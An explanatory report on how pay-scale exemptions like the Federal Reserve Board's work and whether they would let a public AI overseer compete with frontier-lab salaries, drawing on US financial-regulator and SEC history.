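# Pay-Scale Exemptions and Staffing a Public AI Overseer Against Frontier-Lab Salaries

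## What is a pay-scale exemption, and why do central banks have one?

A pay-scale exemption legally allows a public body to set staff pay without following the general civil-service pay tables. Central banks are the best-known bodies with this exemption, and some financial regulators have it too.

People who work on AI governance are interested in pay-scale exemptions because AI overseers have a hiring problem. An AI overseer is a public body that tests, supervises or licenses the companies that build the most capable AI models. It needs staff who understand those models, but few people do, and the companies (the "frontier labs", such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI) want to employ the same people. One proposal is to give the overseer the same freedom over pay as a central bank, and to add staff on loan from the labs. Whether that would keep enough expertise in the public sector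 depends partly on what that freedom consists of.

### How ordinary government pay works

The General Schedule (GS) is the pay table for most white-collar employees of the US federal government. It has fifteen grades, which reflect how demanding a job is, and each grade has ten steps, which an employee climbs mostly through length of service. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency, publishes the table every year. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-GS* (2026) lists base pay of $22,584 for grade 1, step 1, the lowest level. Base pay for grade 15, step 10, the highest, is $164,301, according to My Federal Retirement, a private guide for federal employees. Agencies have no say in the yearly rise. The President set it at 1 per cent for January 2026 by executive order, according to OPM's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026).

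Locality pay raises base pay by a percentage that varies with the local labour market. The increase is 33.94 per cent around Washington, according to OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026), and 46.34 per cent around San Francisco, according to FEDweek's *Salary Table 2026-SF* (2026).

Base and locality pay together also may not exceed level IV of the Executive Schedule, a separate five-level scale for the government's top officials. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) lists level IV at $197,200. In the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's table for Dallas, *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), grade 15 pay rises by about $5,400 a step until step 7, at $193,005. Steps 8, 9 and 10 all pay $197,200, so an employee who has reached step 8 gets no raise from the last two steps.

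The cap reduces pay most where wages are highest. Without it, the top step of grade 15 would pay about $220,100 in Washington and about $240,400 in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. The cap therefore lowers pay by some $23,000 a year in Washington and some $43,000 in San Francisco. Senior specialists and scientists can move to a separate scale, but its maximum is $228,000 at agencies with a certified appraisal system for such staff and $209,600 at the rest, according to OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026).

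### Freedom over pay, hiring and budget

To be "outside the civil service" can mean three different things, and proposals for new agencies often run them together.

Pay freedom is an agency's power to set its own salary ranges. Hiring freedom is the power to recruit without following civil service rules for advertising posts and for examining and ranking applicants. Budget freedom is the power to raise money for salaries without an annual vote by the legislature.

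A public body can have any one of these without the others, but the missing ones limit what it can do. An agency with only hiring freedom can make an offer within weeks, but only at a General Schedule salary. If it has only pay freedom, it can offer $400,000, but the money must come from a budget that someone else has fixed. With a payroll of $10 million, the exemption would let it employ 25 people at $400,000 instead of 50 at $200,000, but not 50 at the higher rate.

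The Federal Reserve Board has all three freedoms, so it is a good example of a pay-scale exemption, though a rather favorable one. The Board is the Washington body that oversees the twelve regional Federal Reserve Banks and, together with them, runs US monetary policy. Its hiring freedom lets it take applications through its own site rather than OPM's, and it fills some posts in as little as three weeks, according to the Federal Reserve's *Careers FAQs*. It does not use the government's special appointment route for veterans, but it fills every post by competition rather than through personal connections.

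Section 10 of the Federal Reserve Act gives the Federal Reserve Board its budget freedom. Twice a year, the Board may charge the Reserve Banks, in proportion to their capital and surplus, enough to cover its expected expenses and salaries, plus any deficit from the previous half-year. Under the Act, this money "shall not be construed to be Government funds or appropriated moneys". Congress can call the Board's officials to testify about their spending, but it does not vote on the amount.

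### The law behind the Board's exemption

Congress gave the Board freedom over pay and hiring in the original Federal Reserve Act of 1913. Section 11 let the Board employ the experts and clerks it needed, set their salaries, and appoint them without regard to the Civil Service Act of 1883. But it left the President free to place those employees in the "classified service", the part of the government under civil-service rules.

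The Banking Act of 1933 went further by amending section 10 so that the employment, pay, leave and expenses of the Board's staff "shall be governed solely by the provisions of this Act", specific amendments to it, and the Board's own consistent regulations. The exemption's legal force has since depended mainly on the word "solely".

In November 1940 the Ramspeck Act gave President Franklin Roosevelt wide power to bring federal employees under civil-service rules. Marriner Eccles, the Board's chairman, wanted his staff left out. According to the papers in Eccles (1941), the Board drafted a letter for Roosevelt to send to the Civil Service Commission. An aide took it to the White House on 27 December, where a secretary retyped it on White House stationery and Roosevelt signed it. On 3 January 1941 the commissioners replied that they would "be guided accordingly".

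Eccles gave four reasons for the exemption, and they differ from the ones people give today. First, the Board's money came from the Reserve Banks, not from Congress. Second, the Board's roughly 450 employees belonged to one organisation with more than 11,000 others at the Reserve Banks, and it made no sense to split them by moving only the Board's staff into the civil service, which was all the President could do without new legislation. Third, the staff already had a retirement scheme that cost the government nothing. Fourth, a Senate committee was about to study the whole system of bank supervision, so it was the wrong time for a change. The exemption was originally about who controlled the Board and who paid for it, and Eccles did not argue that the Board would lose staff to better-paid jobs in banking.

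The argument resumed in 1979. The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 had created the Senior Executive Service, a single corps for top managers across the government, and OPM held that the Board's senior staff belonged in it. The dispute went to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office. GAO's decision *Applicability of Senior Executive Service* (B-195418, 1979) sets out the reasoning on each side.

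OPM based its case on the 1913 loophole, arguing that the Board's independence was conditional because the President had always been able to put its staff under civil-service rules. In April 1941 an executive order put all posts in the classified service unless the rules made an exception for them. In December 1941 another order listed the Board's posts in "Schedule A", a set of jobs for which candidates need not sit a competitive examination. OPM reasoned that the Board's posts would not have needed an exception if the system did not cover them. It concluded that the Board's staff must have been in the civil service all along, exempt from its examinations, which gave the Board its hiring freedom, but from little else.

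GAO sided with the Board. It took the exchange of 1940–41 as proof that Roosevelt had meant to exclude the Board's staff altogether, and it found nothing in the two executive orders that contradicted this. It then applied the standard rule that a later law on a general subject does not repeal an earlier law on a specific one without saying so. Congress had dealt with the Board's staff by name in 1913 and 1933, but its 1978 law covered government managers in general and never mentioned the Board. Because both laws could operate together, GAO concluded that both remained in force.

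This was an auditor's opinion, not a court's judgment, but its logic is useful to anyone drafting a law for a new agency. An exemption in the agency's own statute survives general civil service reforms. An exemption based on an executive order or a waiver from the personnel agency lacks that protection, because whoever granted it can withdraw it. Even a statutory exemption protects only against unintended changes, so Congress can still cut the Board's pay by naming the Board in a law, as some members of Congress attempted in 2025.

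### How the Board sets pay

Although the Board had complete legal control over its salaries, its salary structure paralleled the federal government's until 1989, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supporting Statement for the Compensation and Salary Surveys* (2023). The Board abandoned that structure because it was losing key staff, "especially economists, attorneys, and financial analysts", because it struggled to hire experienced professionals and the best graduates, and because staff who thought themselves underpaid had low morale. The exemption permitted higher pay but did not require it, so the Board could still end up with the recruitment troubles of an ordinary agency.

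Since then, the Board has broadly relied on surveys of other employers to set pay. It has its own grades, prefixed FR, each with a minimum and maximum salary, and it picks benchmark jobs to represent the work of its divisions. Every two years, a consulting firm surveys employers that the Board regards as competitors for staff, and the Board takes part and buys the results. The survey covers salary ranges, average salaries paid, merit increases, working hours, benefits and bonuses. The Board has done this jointly with other federal financial regulators since 2008. It also uses consultants' published data for fields such as information technology, and when it needs information urgently, it phones or emails about ten employers, up to five times a year. Staff use the results to propose new salary ranges and merit increases. The Board makes the final decision, since the Act gives no outside body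 a veto. An entry in the federal data catalogue, *Compensation and Salary Surveys*, updated in January 2026, still describes the surveys as the main basis for the Board's pay.

At the Board, "market pay" means the going rate among the employers it surveys, such as academic institutions, financial organisations and monetary authorities. A panel with more hedge funds would presumably produce a different figure. The choice of employers would matter even more for an AI overseer that copied the method, because it would learn little from a survey of universities and other regulators about what a frontier lab would offer the same candidates.

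The Board is exempt from the government's pay scale, but it has to follow its own fairly strict salary grades, so managers cannot simply pay what a candidate asks. The Board's internal inspector general checked the payroll from January 2019 to March 2020, when 3,112 employees received $498.5 million. Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board's Payroll Controls Are Generally Effective* (2021) found one employee whose base salary had exceeded the maximum for the grade, for five months.

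Vacancy notices give a picture of the current ranges:

- For grades FR-23 to FR-24, a Federal Reserve notice for a limited-term post offers $82,000 to $122,500.
- For grades FR-26 to FR-27, a Federal Reserve notice of February 2026 offers $128,600 to $241,300.
- For grades FR-27 to FR-28, a Federal Reserve notice of April 2026 offers $140,500 to $276,400.
- For an associate director, who sits on a separate ladder for senior officers, the range is $265,900 to $327,200, in the Federal Reserve's *Associate Director, Technology & Administrative Services* (2026).
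- For the head of a division, it is $303,600 to $345,900, in the Federal Reserve's *Director, Reserve Bank Operations and Payment Systems* (2026).

These ranges are for single vacancies, and the maximum for a grade can differ between posts. The last three all extend well above the maximum pay on the General Schedule or the scale for senior scientists. The ranges have also changed considerably over time. In the Federal Reserve's *2012 FR Salary Structures* (2012), the maximum for grade FR-28 was $178,130.

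Congress, not the Board, sets the governors' salaries. The Federal Reserve reported in May 2026 that the chairman earns $203,500 and each of the other governors $183,100. The chairman's post is at level I of the Executive Schedule, which is officially $253,100, but Congress has frozen the pay of some senior appointees below the official rates, which may explain the difference. The head of a division earns at least $100,000 more than the chairman. Reuters' *At least 113 staffers at U.S. Fed earn more than Janet Yellen* (2014) reported, after a freedom-of-information request, that at least 113 of the Board's staff already earned more than Yellen, who then chaired it. They averaged $246,506 before bonuses, while she earned $201,700.

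Some staff earning more than their leaders, as happens here, is probably unavoidable if the law caps only the leaders' pay. This arrangement keeps specialists' pay out of the political disputes over public figures' salaries. It also attracts public criticism, which a new agency without the Federal Reserve's standing might find harder to withstand.

### The Bank of England and the European Central Bank

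The Bank of England and the European Central Bank (ECB) have similar freedom to set pay, but on different legal grounds. The Bank of England's staff are not civil servants, and the Bank sets their pay under its own governing board, the Court of Directors. Levies on financial firms cover much of the cost of its policy and supervisory work. At the ECB, the Governing Council sets the staff's conditions of employment on a proposal from the Executive Board, and these are separate from the staff rules of the other EU institutions.

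The EU also protects national central banks from their own governments. In its assessment of their legal independence, the ECB holds that a member state may not impair a national central bank's ability "to employ and retain the qualified staff" it needs for its tasks under the treaties. A government may not gain influence over the bank's staff policy, and it must work out any change to the law on staff pay with the bank. The same protection covers pensions. The ECB does not rule out pay cuts, but it insists that the bank keep control of any money saved, so that a treasury has nothing to gain by ordering them.

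The ECB treats control over staff pay as part of financial independence, alongside control of the budget and the accounts. The US Congress made the same connection in 1933, when it put the clauses on staff pay and assessments in a single sentence.

### Independence, recruitment and what the exemption leaves out

Central banks defend the exemption on two grounds, independence and recruitment. A government that controls the salaries of a central bank's economists can punish them for unwelcome advice without dismissing anyone. The Board told OPM in 1979 that the 1933 amendment was meant to secure the Board's control over "its own internal management policies", and GAO agreed. The Board gave recruitment as the reason for its change of policy in 1989 and still gives it as the reason for its surveys.

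The independence argument is hard to apply to an AI overseer. It rests on a settled view that politicians should not direct interest rates. No comparable consensus exists about AI, and an overseer inside a government department, under a minister, could hardly use the argument. The recruitment argument fits better, since the overseer faces the same difficulty that the Board described in 1989. But the Board's account only lists reasons for acting. It gives no figures on how many people left before and after the change, so we cannot tell from it how much the higher pay achieved.

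A pay-scale exemption, however well drafted, allows an agency to pay higher salaries but doesn't provide the money for them. The Federal Reserve Board can afford its salaries because it can charge them to the twelve regional Reserve Banks, which have their own earnings. An AI overseer would need a similar source of funds, such as a levy on the labs, or a legislature willing to approve the larger payroll every year.

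A pay-scale exemption also does not give a government body company shares to offer, while a frontier lab can offer its employees a stake in its growth. Public employment may even require a recruit to give up shares she already owns. Board employees, their spouses and their minor children may not own bank stock, bonds or stock options, though limited waivers exist. If an AI overseer had the same rule for the firms it supervises, an engineer arriving from a lab would have to sell her stake in it, and the overseer might still be unable to match her old salary.

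## How large is the gap between public pay and frontier-lab pay?

Frontier labs pay new PhDs about twice as much as the US government can pay most of its staff. They pay senior researchers more than four times the maximum salary for government scientists. Much of the labs' pay is in company shares, so the gap in salary alone is much smaller. An AI overseer with the Federal Reserve Board's pay ranges could nearly match the labs' salaries, but that would close only about a fifth of the gap in total pay.

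### What public bodies can pay

The usual benchmark for US government pay is the GS-15 cap of $197,200 ($195,200 in 2025). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing frontier models, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST can pay a few people up to $228,000 on the senior-scientist scale.

Agencies can also add a yearly bonus of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with OPM's approval, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Salary and bonus together may not exceed the top rate of the Executive Schedule ($250,600 in 2025, $253,100 now) unless OPM grants an exception called "critical position pay". A 25 per cent bonus on the capped salary brings the total to $246,500. The Board's range for grades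 FR-27 to FR-28 ends at $276,400, so without any new law, a US overseer could get within $30,000 of what the Board offers a specialist. However, it would have to award the full bonus every year, and candidates would probably trust a bonus less than a salary.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, pays its technical staff a civil-service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance". AISI's *Misuse Red Team* advert, open until the end of September 2026, lists five pay levels from £65,000 to £145,000. At the top level, a £70,395 allowance nearly doubles the £74,605 base. AISI also contributes 28.97 per cent of the base to the employee's pension, which is about £21,600 at the top level.

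These totals have not changed since an earlier AI Security Institute advert, *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, which listed a top-level base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230. The base has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so a new recruit at that level gains only about £1,700 a year in extra pension contributions.

### What the labs usually pay

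A lab normally offers a base salary plus equity, meaning shares or rights to shares that the employee receives in stages over several years. Some recruits also get a signing award.

Base salaries are the easiest part of pay to check because employers publish them. In separate adverts, Anthropic offers $315,000 to $405,000 for an engineer with at least five years' experience of systems programming or infrastructure, and $320,000 to $405,000 for a product engineer. Zero G Talent's *Software Engineer at Anthropic*, a summary of 69 of the company's job postings, gives a median range of $320,000 to $405,000 for mid-level engineers and $323,000 to $485,000 for the more senior "staff" engineers, so the minimum hardly changes with seniority. OpenAI's base salaries look somewhat lower. Pin, a recruitment software company, puts the average at $292,115 for OpenAI and $387,500 for Anthropic among employees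 on H-1B visas, the US visa for skilled foreign workers.

Seniority raises pay mainly through equity. InterviewPal's *Anthropic Software Engineer Salaries*, updated in April 2026, lists total annual pay of $562,500 for a senior engineer and $746,404 for a lead engineer. Both have a base salary of $320,000, and the lead engineer's extra pay is all in shares. These figures come from a small number of employee reports, but the base salaries match Anthropic's adverts. Mahmood, using the pay-comparison site Levels.fyi, also puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies above $500,000.

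The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* says that new PhDs who join AI companies frequently receive twice the cap on ordinary federal pay, and that senior researchers receive five times the cap or more. At the 2025 cap, those multiples come to about $390,000 for a new PhD and at least $976,000 for a senior researcher.

Company accounts point to still higher pay. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per person per month, according to *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026), which draws on the company's updated share prospectus. That is about $1.28 million per employee a year. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's share awards alone averaged $1.5 million across about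 4,000 employees.

OpenAI's London office is the closest rival to AISI with published accounts. It employed an average of 110 people in 2025 and spent £258 million on them, including £87.3 million in wages and salaries and £168 million in share awards (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Per person, that is about £794,000 in salary, or five times AISI's highest salary, and £2.3 million in total, or sixteen times. The average total was £1.1 million a year earlier (BriefTea, *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*), so it doubled while AISI's pay bands did not change.

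These averages overstate what a typical recruit gets. A few very large awards can raise an average a lot, particularly in an office of 110 people, and the figures cover executives as well as engineers. The figures also measure the cost to the company, which depends on how accountants value the shares. The London salary figure is so far above the salaries in Anthropic's US adverts that it probably includes bonuses. Still, the accounts are more recent than most of the pay estimates and do not rely on volunteered data, so the estimates may well be too low for late 2026.

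The gap almost disappears outside the frontier labs. Pin quotes Levels.fyi figures showing that median total pay for all US AI engineers peaked at $295,000 in March 2024 and then fell to $228,500, which is almost exactly the top of NIST's senior-scientist scale. An overseer that needed competent AI engineers, but not people from the frontier labs, could hire many in the US without an exemption. London may be harder, since start-ups there also pay far more than AISI. Mehan (2026) reports in *Why London’s AI engineers are worth £360,000+* that his company, Jack & Jill, raised its minimum salary for engineers from £240,000 to £360,000.

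### The extreme packages

The best-known pay figures concern very few people. According to Fortune (2026), the fiercest competition is for fewer than 1,000 research scientists who can build the most advanced language models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta was offering some of them signing bonuses of up to $100 million. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), an essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that a Meta spokesman denied anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, puts Meta's largest packages at $300 million over four years. Other reports give figures above $1 billion for one person.

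No public body will match these offers, and trying would be a poor use of money, because even Meta has had trouble keeping its recruits. The one with the reported billion-dollar package left after a year, according to Kabir. 宁 cites figures from the data provider People in AI, which counted 778 research scientists joining Meta in a year and 785 leaving. The same data put the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at 0.8 years, but that is weaker evidence of people leaving because Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150 per cent, so most of them were recent arrivals.

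### How much of the gap would an exemption close?

The table compares yearly lab pay with the most that two kinds of public employer could offer. The ordinary federal maximum is the GS-15 cap for the first two rows and the top of the senior-scientist scale for the rest. The Board's maximum comes from its recent vacancy notices, and its grades correspond only approximately to the career stages. The lab figures for new PhDs and senior researchers come from the Federation of American Scientists' ratios, and those for engineers come from InterviewPal. The last lab figure is based on Meta's reported pay of $300 million over four years.

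| Career stage | Lab pay | Ordinary federal maximum | Ratio of lab to federal pay | Federal Reserve Board maximum | Ratio of lab to Board pay | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New PhD | $390,000 | $197,200 | 2.0 | $241,300 | 1.6 | 23% |
| Senior engineer | $562,500 | $197,200 | 2.9 | $276,400 | 2.0 | 22% |
| Lead engineer | $746,400 | $228,000 | 3.3 | $327,200 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Senior researcher | $976,000 or more | $228,000 | 4.3 | $345,900 | 2.8 | 16% |
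| A few star researchers | $75 million | $228,000 | 329 | $345,900 | 217 | 0.2% |

The first row understates the gap, because a new PhD would normally start several grades below GS-15. The second may overstate how much the exemption helps. If the senior engineer's lab pay were Anthropic's average cost of $1.28 million, the Board's salary would close 7 per cent of the gap, not 22 per cent.

The exemption closes much more of the gap when only salaries are compared. Anthropic's typical minimum salary for an engineer is about $320,000, or $122,800 above the GS-15 cap. The Board's $276,400 salary would close almost two-thirds of that difference, and its pay for an associate director would close all of it.

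Equity is much harder to replace. OpenAI told investors that its share awards came to $4.4 billion in 2024, or 119 per cent of its revenue, according to Muppidi's *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars*. The company could award more than its sales would have covered because investors expected the shares to be worth a lot later. A public body would have to match the awards in cash.

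In principle, a law written in the same terms as the Board's would let an overseer pay more than the Board does, even $1 million. Pay would then be limited by the overseer's budget and by politicians' willingness to defend a salary nearly five times that of the Federal Reserve's chairman.

### Who would accept the public offer?

Pay is only part of what candidates weigh up. In a simple model, a candidate joins the overseer if:

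**P + M + F ≥ L**

P is the public salary and L is the lab's offer. M is the pay the candidate would give up, because of the mission, to work for the overseer instead of the lab. F is the expected later gain from having served, such as a better job. All four are amounts per year of service.

M is a difference between two jobs, so someone who thinks a safety team inside a lab does as much good as a government testing team has an M of zero, however public-spirited she is. Someone who dislikes bureaucracy may have a negative M.

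Suppose a new PhD with a lab offer of $390,000 plans to serve for two years and expects the experience to raise her later pay by $40,000 a year for five years. Ignoring interest, that gain is $200,000, or $100,000 for each year of service. At the GS-15 cap of $197,200, she joins if she values the mission at $92,800 a year or more. At the Board's $241,300, the threshold falls to $48,700. The exemption nearly halves her net loss, from 24 per cent of her lab offer to 12 per cent.

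A senior researcher with a lab offer of $976,000 already has a reputation, so public service adds little to her prospects, and time away from the frontier may even harm them. If F is zero, she would have to value the mission at $748,000 a year to accept the top senior-scientist salary. At the Board's $345,900, she would still have to value the mission at $630,100 a year, or 65 per cent of her lab offer.

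The later gains in these examples are invented, but the difference between the two candidates does not depend much on them. A pay rise recruits only people whose M lies between the old threshold and the new one. Many new PhDs might give up $50,000 a year for work they believe in but not $90,000. Far fewer senior researchers are likely to have an M between $630,100 and $748,000. Most of those who would give up $630,100 would also give up $748,000, so they would have come without the rise.

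In the model, the exemption also appears to work better for hiring junior staff than for keeping them. After a few years the new PhD is a senior engineer, and her lab offer has risen to $562,500. She has already gained most of the career benefit of public service, so F for another year is close to zero. Even at the Board's $276,400, she has to value the mission at $286,100 a year to stay, almost six times as much as when she joined.

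Some senior people accept large pay cuts. AISI's technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that many top industry researchers have sought university posts at drastically lower salaries for more freedom in their research. Another likely reason is that researchers who have already made a fortune from shares can take lower pay for work they value without hardship, although rules on holding lab shares may make it costly for them to join an overseer. An overseer can hire such people, but it cannot count on a steady supply of them.

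### What would a hundred specialists cost?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated what CAISI would need in order to do all the work that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan assigns to it. IFP assumes a salary of $195,200, the 2025 cap, for each technical employee and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover overhead. It took that multiplier from the ratio of NIST's internal operating costs to its salaries. The full cost per person is therefore about $351,400, including $156,200 of overhead.

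Higher salaries need not raise overhead in proportion, since an engineer on $1 million uses the same desk as one on $195,200. With overhead fixed at $156,200 a person, the costs are as follows:

| Salary | Full cost per person | Cost of 100 staff | Staff affordable on $15 million | Staff affordable on $84 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $195,200 | $351,400 | $35.1 million | 42 | 239 |
| $500,000 | $656,200 | $65.6 million | 22 | 128 |
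| $1,000,000 | $1,156,200 | $115.6 million | 12 | 72 |

CAISI's budget is about $15 million, and IFP proposes $84 million. The last two columns assume that CAISI would spend every dollar on technical staff, so their figures are upper limits. The totals at the higher salaries are slightly low, because some overhead, such as retirement contributions, rises with pay.

At CAISI's present size, its budget limits hiring before the pay cap does. Employing 100 specialists at the GS-15 cap would cost more than twice that budget, and more than the $27 million the administration has requested for the 2027 financial year. If CAISI received an exemption from the cap but no extra money, and paid its specialists $500,000 each, it could employ about half as many.

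A budget of $84 million would cover a hundred people at $500,000, with $18 million left for computing, contractors and support staff, but it would not cover a hundred at $1 million. An overseer doesn't need to pay everyone the same, however. Ninety specialists at the cap and ten at $1 million would cost $43.2 million, only $8 million more than a hundred at the cap. If a few experienced people can direct the work of many less experienced ones, this mix is probably the best use of an exemption, though the ninety might resent earning a fifth as much as the ten.

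All these sums are small for the US government. IFP points out that $84 million is about the price of one F-35A fighter. It also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its budget to testing AI as Britain does.

### What money does not measure

Some advantages of each job are missing from the pay figures but raise or lower M in the model. One is computing power, which mostly favours the labs. IFP's plan sets compute at 8 per cent of the cost of staff and overhead, or less than $6 million a year. That may be enough for testing. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that working on models others have already trained takes millions of dollars a year in compute, while training an industry-scale model can cost tens or hundreds of millions. A researcher who wants to build such models will not be able to do so at an overseer, whatever the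 salary.

Access to unreleased models partly makes up for lower public pay. On its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, the AI Security Institute (AISI) promises technical staff access to several companies' frontier models before release. Lab employees ordinarily see only their own company's unreleased models, though they may also see how their colleagues trained them, which outside testers usually do not. AISI also offers its researchers opportunities to publish and freedom from "product pressure".

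Good colleagues attract more good colleagues, so a well-chosen senior appointment can help with recruitment beyond the work that person does. Losing leaders can make recruitment harder. AISI's careers page quotes two well-known researchers praising it, Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, and identifies both by their former posts there.

An agency that hires slowly can lose a candidate who would have accepted its salary, because a lab's offer may expire before the agency makes one. According to Mahmood, OPM has let agencies bypass most ordinary hiring rules for technical AI jobs until 2028. Mahmood considers attracting good candidates harder than selecting them. AISI's *Misuse Red Team* advert lists six hiring stages, from an initial assessment to an interview with senior leaders.

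Security clearance can rule people out whatever the salary. AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical roles and will sponsor visas, but the two more common levels of UK vetting usually require at least two years' recent residence in the country, and the highest usually requires ten. Not every post needs vetting, but the Strategic Awareness post did, so an engineer arriving straight from San Francisco could not have taken it.

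Location affects hiring differently in the US and the UK. Of the 69 Anthropic postings that Zero G Talent counted, 49 were in San Francisco and 13 in New York, which means many candidates for an overseer in Washington would have to move across the country. AISI has its main office in central London, where OpenAI also has a base, so it can recruit lab employees who want to stay in the city, but its own staff can leave for a lab just as easily. In April 2026 OpenAI leased an office in King's Cross with room for 544 people, almost five times its average UK workforce in 2025.

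## Has paying above the scale worked elsewhere in government?

Some US financial regulators have been free to pay above the General Schedule since 1989. Where figures exist for the years before and after an exemption, fewer staff left afterwards, but much of the fall came before the higher salaries took effect. For years, the technical agencies that Congress exempted later made little use of their permission to pay more.

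### Bank regulators and the 1989 comparability rule

Before 1989, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board got around federal pay limits on its own authority. The Board supervised about 3,000 savings associations, banks that mainly make home loans. From 1972 it set up three subsidiaries, two of them specifically to avoid the limits, and paid their top executives six-figure salaries when the civil-service maximum was $75,500. GAO concluded that the subsidiaries' more than 500 staff were federal employees and that their exemption was illegal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Exemptions to Federal Pay Limit Called Illegal*.

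Congress allowed higher pay at six regulators through the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery and Enforcement Act of 1989 (FIRREA), under which they gained or kept the power to set salaries outside the General Schedule. They include the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In return, they took on a duty of pay comparability, described in GAO's *Financial Regulators* (2007). Each of the six must tell the others and Congress what it pays and "seek to maintain comparability" with the others. All but the FDIC must also seek comparability with the Federal Reserve Board, which has no such duty itself but shares its pay figures.

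Under the rule, regulators compare their pay with that of other regulators, not banks. This can stop the FDIC from poaching the OCC's examiners, but it does nothing directly to stop a bank from hiring them. The rule also allows pay to differ between agencies. In San Francisco in 2006, the regulator of savings associations added 46.7 per cent to base pay and the OCC added 28 per cent. Officials told GAO they had never aimed at identical packages.

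GAO counted 15,627 people who left nine of the regulators voluntarily between 1990 and 2006, and 86 per cent of them left the federal government altogether. Moves between financial regulators peaked at 97 in 1991 and fell as low as 16 in 1997. Some officials credited the comparability rule. That is plausible, but GAO's data begin in 1990, a year after the rule, so we cannot tell from them whether such moves were more common without it. The officials also said their main competitors for staff were private employers.

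This rule would be hard to apply to an AI overseer, which has no well-paid sister agencies to compare its pay with. Congress could instead tie the overseer's pay to that of the financial regulators, which would give it roughly the Board's salary ranges.

### The Securities and Exchange Commission before and after 2002

Congress kept two financial regulators on the ordinary government pay scale until 2002: the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which polices futures and similar contracts. The SEC therefore offers something close to a before-and-after test of higher pay.

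The SEC lost about a third of its staff, more than 1,000 people, between 1998 and 2000. Current and former employees surveyed for GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2001) gave pay as the main reason for leaving. The average tenure of an SEC examiner fell from 2.9 years in 1992 to 1.9 years in 1999, according to GAO's *SEC Operations* (2002). The SEC estimated that new employees took about two years to become fully productive, so the typical examiner left at around that point. People in the industry complained that inexperienced examiners took longer and sometimes concentrated on procedural violations instead of substantive ones.

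In January 2002 a new law exempted the SEC from the federal pay rules and required it to seek pay comparability with the six FIRREA agencies and the CFTC. None of them had to match the SEC in return. The CFTC received a similar power in May. SEC officials expected staff to continue leaving for much higher private-sector salaries, but thought that "pay parity", as they called it, might keep them a year or two longer.

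The table shows what happened to turnover and vacancies. The turnover rates for 2000 and 2001 cover attorneys, accountants and examiners.

| Date | Annual turnover | Unfilled posts | Relevant changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 15% | – | – |
| 2001 | 9% | About 250 (September) | OPM approves updated special pay rates in March |
| 2002 | – | – | Pay parity starts in May |
| September 2003 | – | 782 | Congress has funded 842 new posts |
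| March 2004 | – | 454 | Faster hiring procedures in use since mid-2003 |
| 2005 | 7.5% | – | – |

Turnover fell by half, or 7.5 percentage points, and GAO listed pay parity first among the reasons. But six of those points came by 2001, before the law passed. The special pay rates may explain part of that early fall, and some staff may have stayed because they expected parity. The end of the dot-com boom probably explains more of it, because law firms and banks then had fewer jobs to offer.

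The effect of higher pay is no easier to isolate after 2002. After accounting scandals brought down the energy company Enron in December 2001 and the telecoms company WorldCom in July 2002, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and the SEC's budget rose to $716 million in 2003. GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2004) puts the increase at 45 per cent, and GAO's *Securities and Exchange Commission* (2006) at 39 per cent. The extra money paid for more staff and better computers as well as higher salaries, and the scandals may have made the work more attractive.

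The vacancies rose because Congress created posts faster than the SEC could fill them. The SEC left $120 million of its 2003 budget unspent, partly because the budget arrived late. Accountants were the hardest to find. The division that reviews company accounts filled only 56 of its 193 vacancies between September 2003 and March 2004. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act had also increased companies' demand for accountants, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a new body that inspects auditors, was recruiting from the same pool. The SEC had matched other regulators' pay just as market pay rose for the people it wanted to hire. An AI overseer created after a public AI failure could easily meet the same problem, since the labs would be hiring safety staff in response to the same event.

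The CFTC is a useful comparison because it had no hiring surge. Its resignations fell from 34 in 2000 (6.6 per cent of staff) to nine in 2006 (2 per cent). More than half of that drop (14 of 25) came by 2001, again before the law. Its workforce still shrank over the same period, from 515 to 446, so fewer resignations did not give it more expertise in total.

A second survey of SEC staff gives better evidence that the money mattered to the people who received it. For *Securities and Exchange Commission Human Capital Survey* (2004), GAO put most of its 2001 questions to a random sample of 531 attorneys, accountants and examiners, and 388 replied. They were significantly happier with their pay than staff had been in 2001, but less happy with their supervisors, how management communicated and the appraisal system. The sample excluded anyone hired in the previous three years and missed those who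 had quit, so it over-represents people inclined to stay. However, that bias cannot easily explain why satisfaction with pay rose while satisfaction with management fell.

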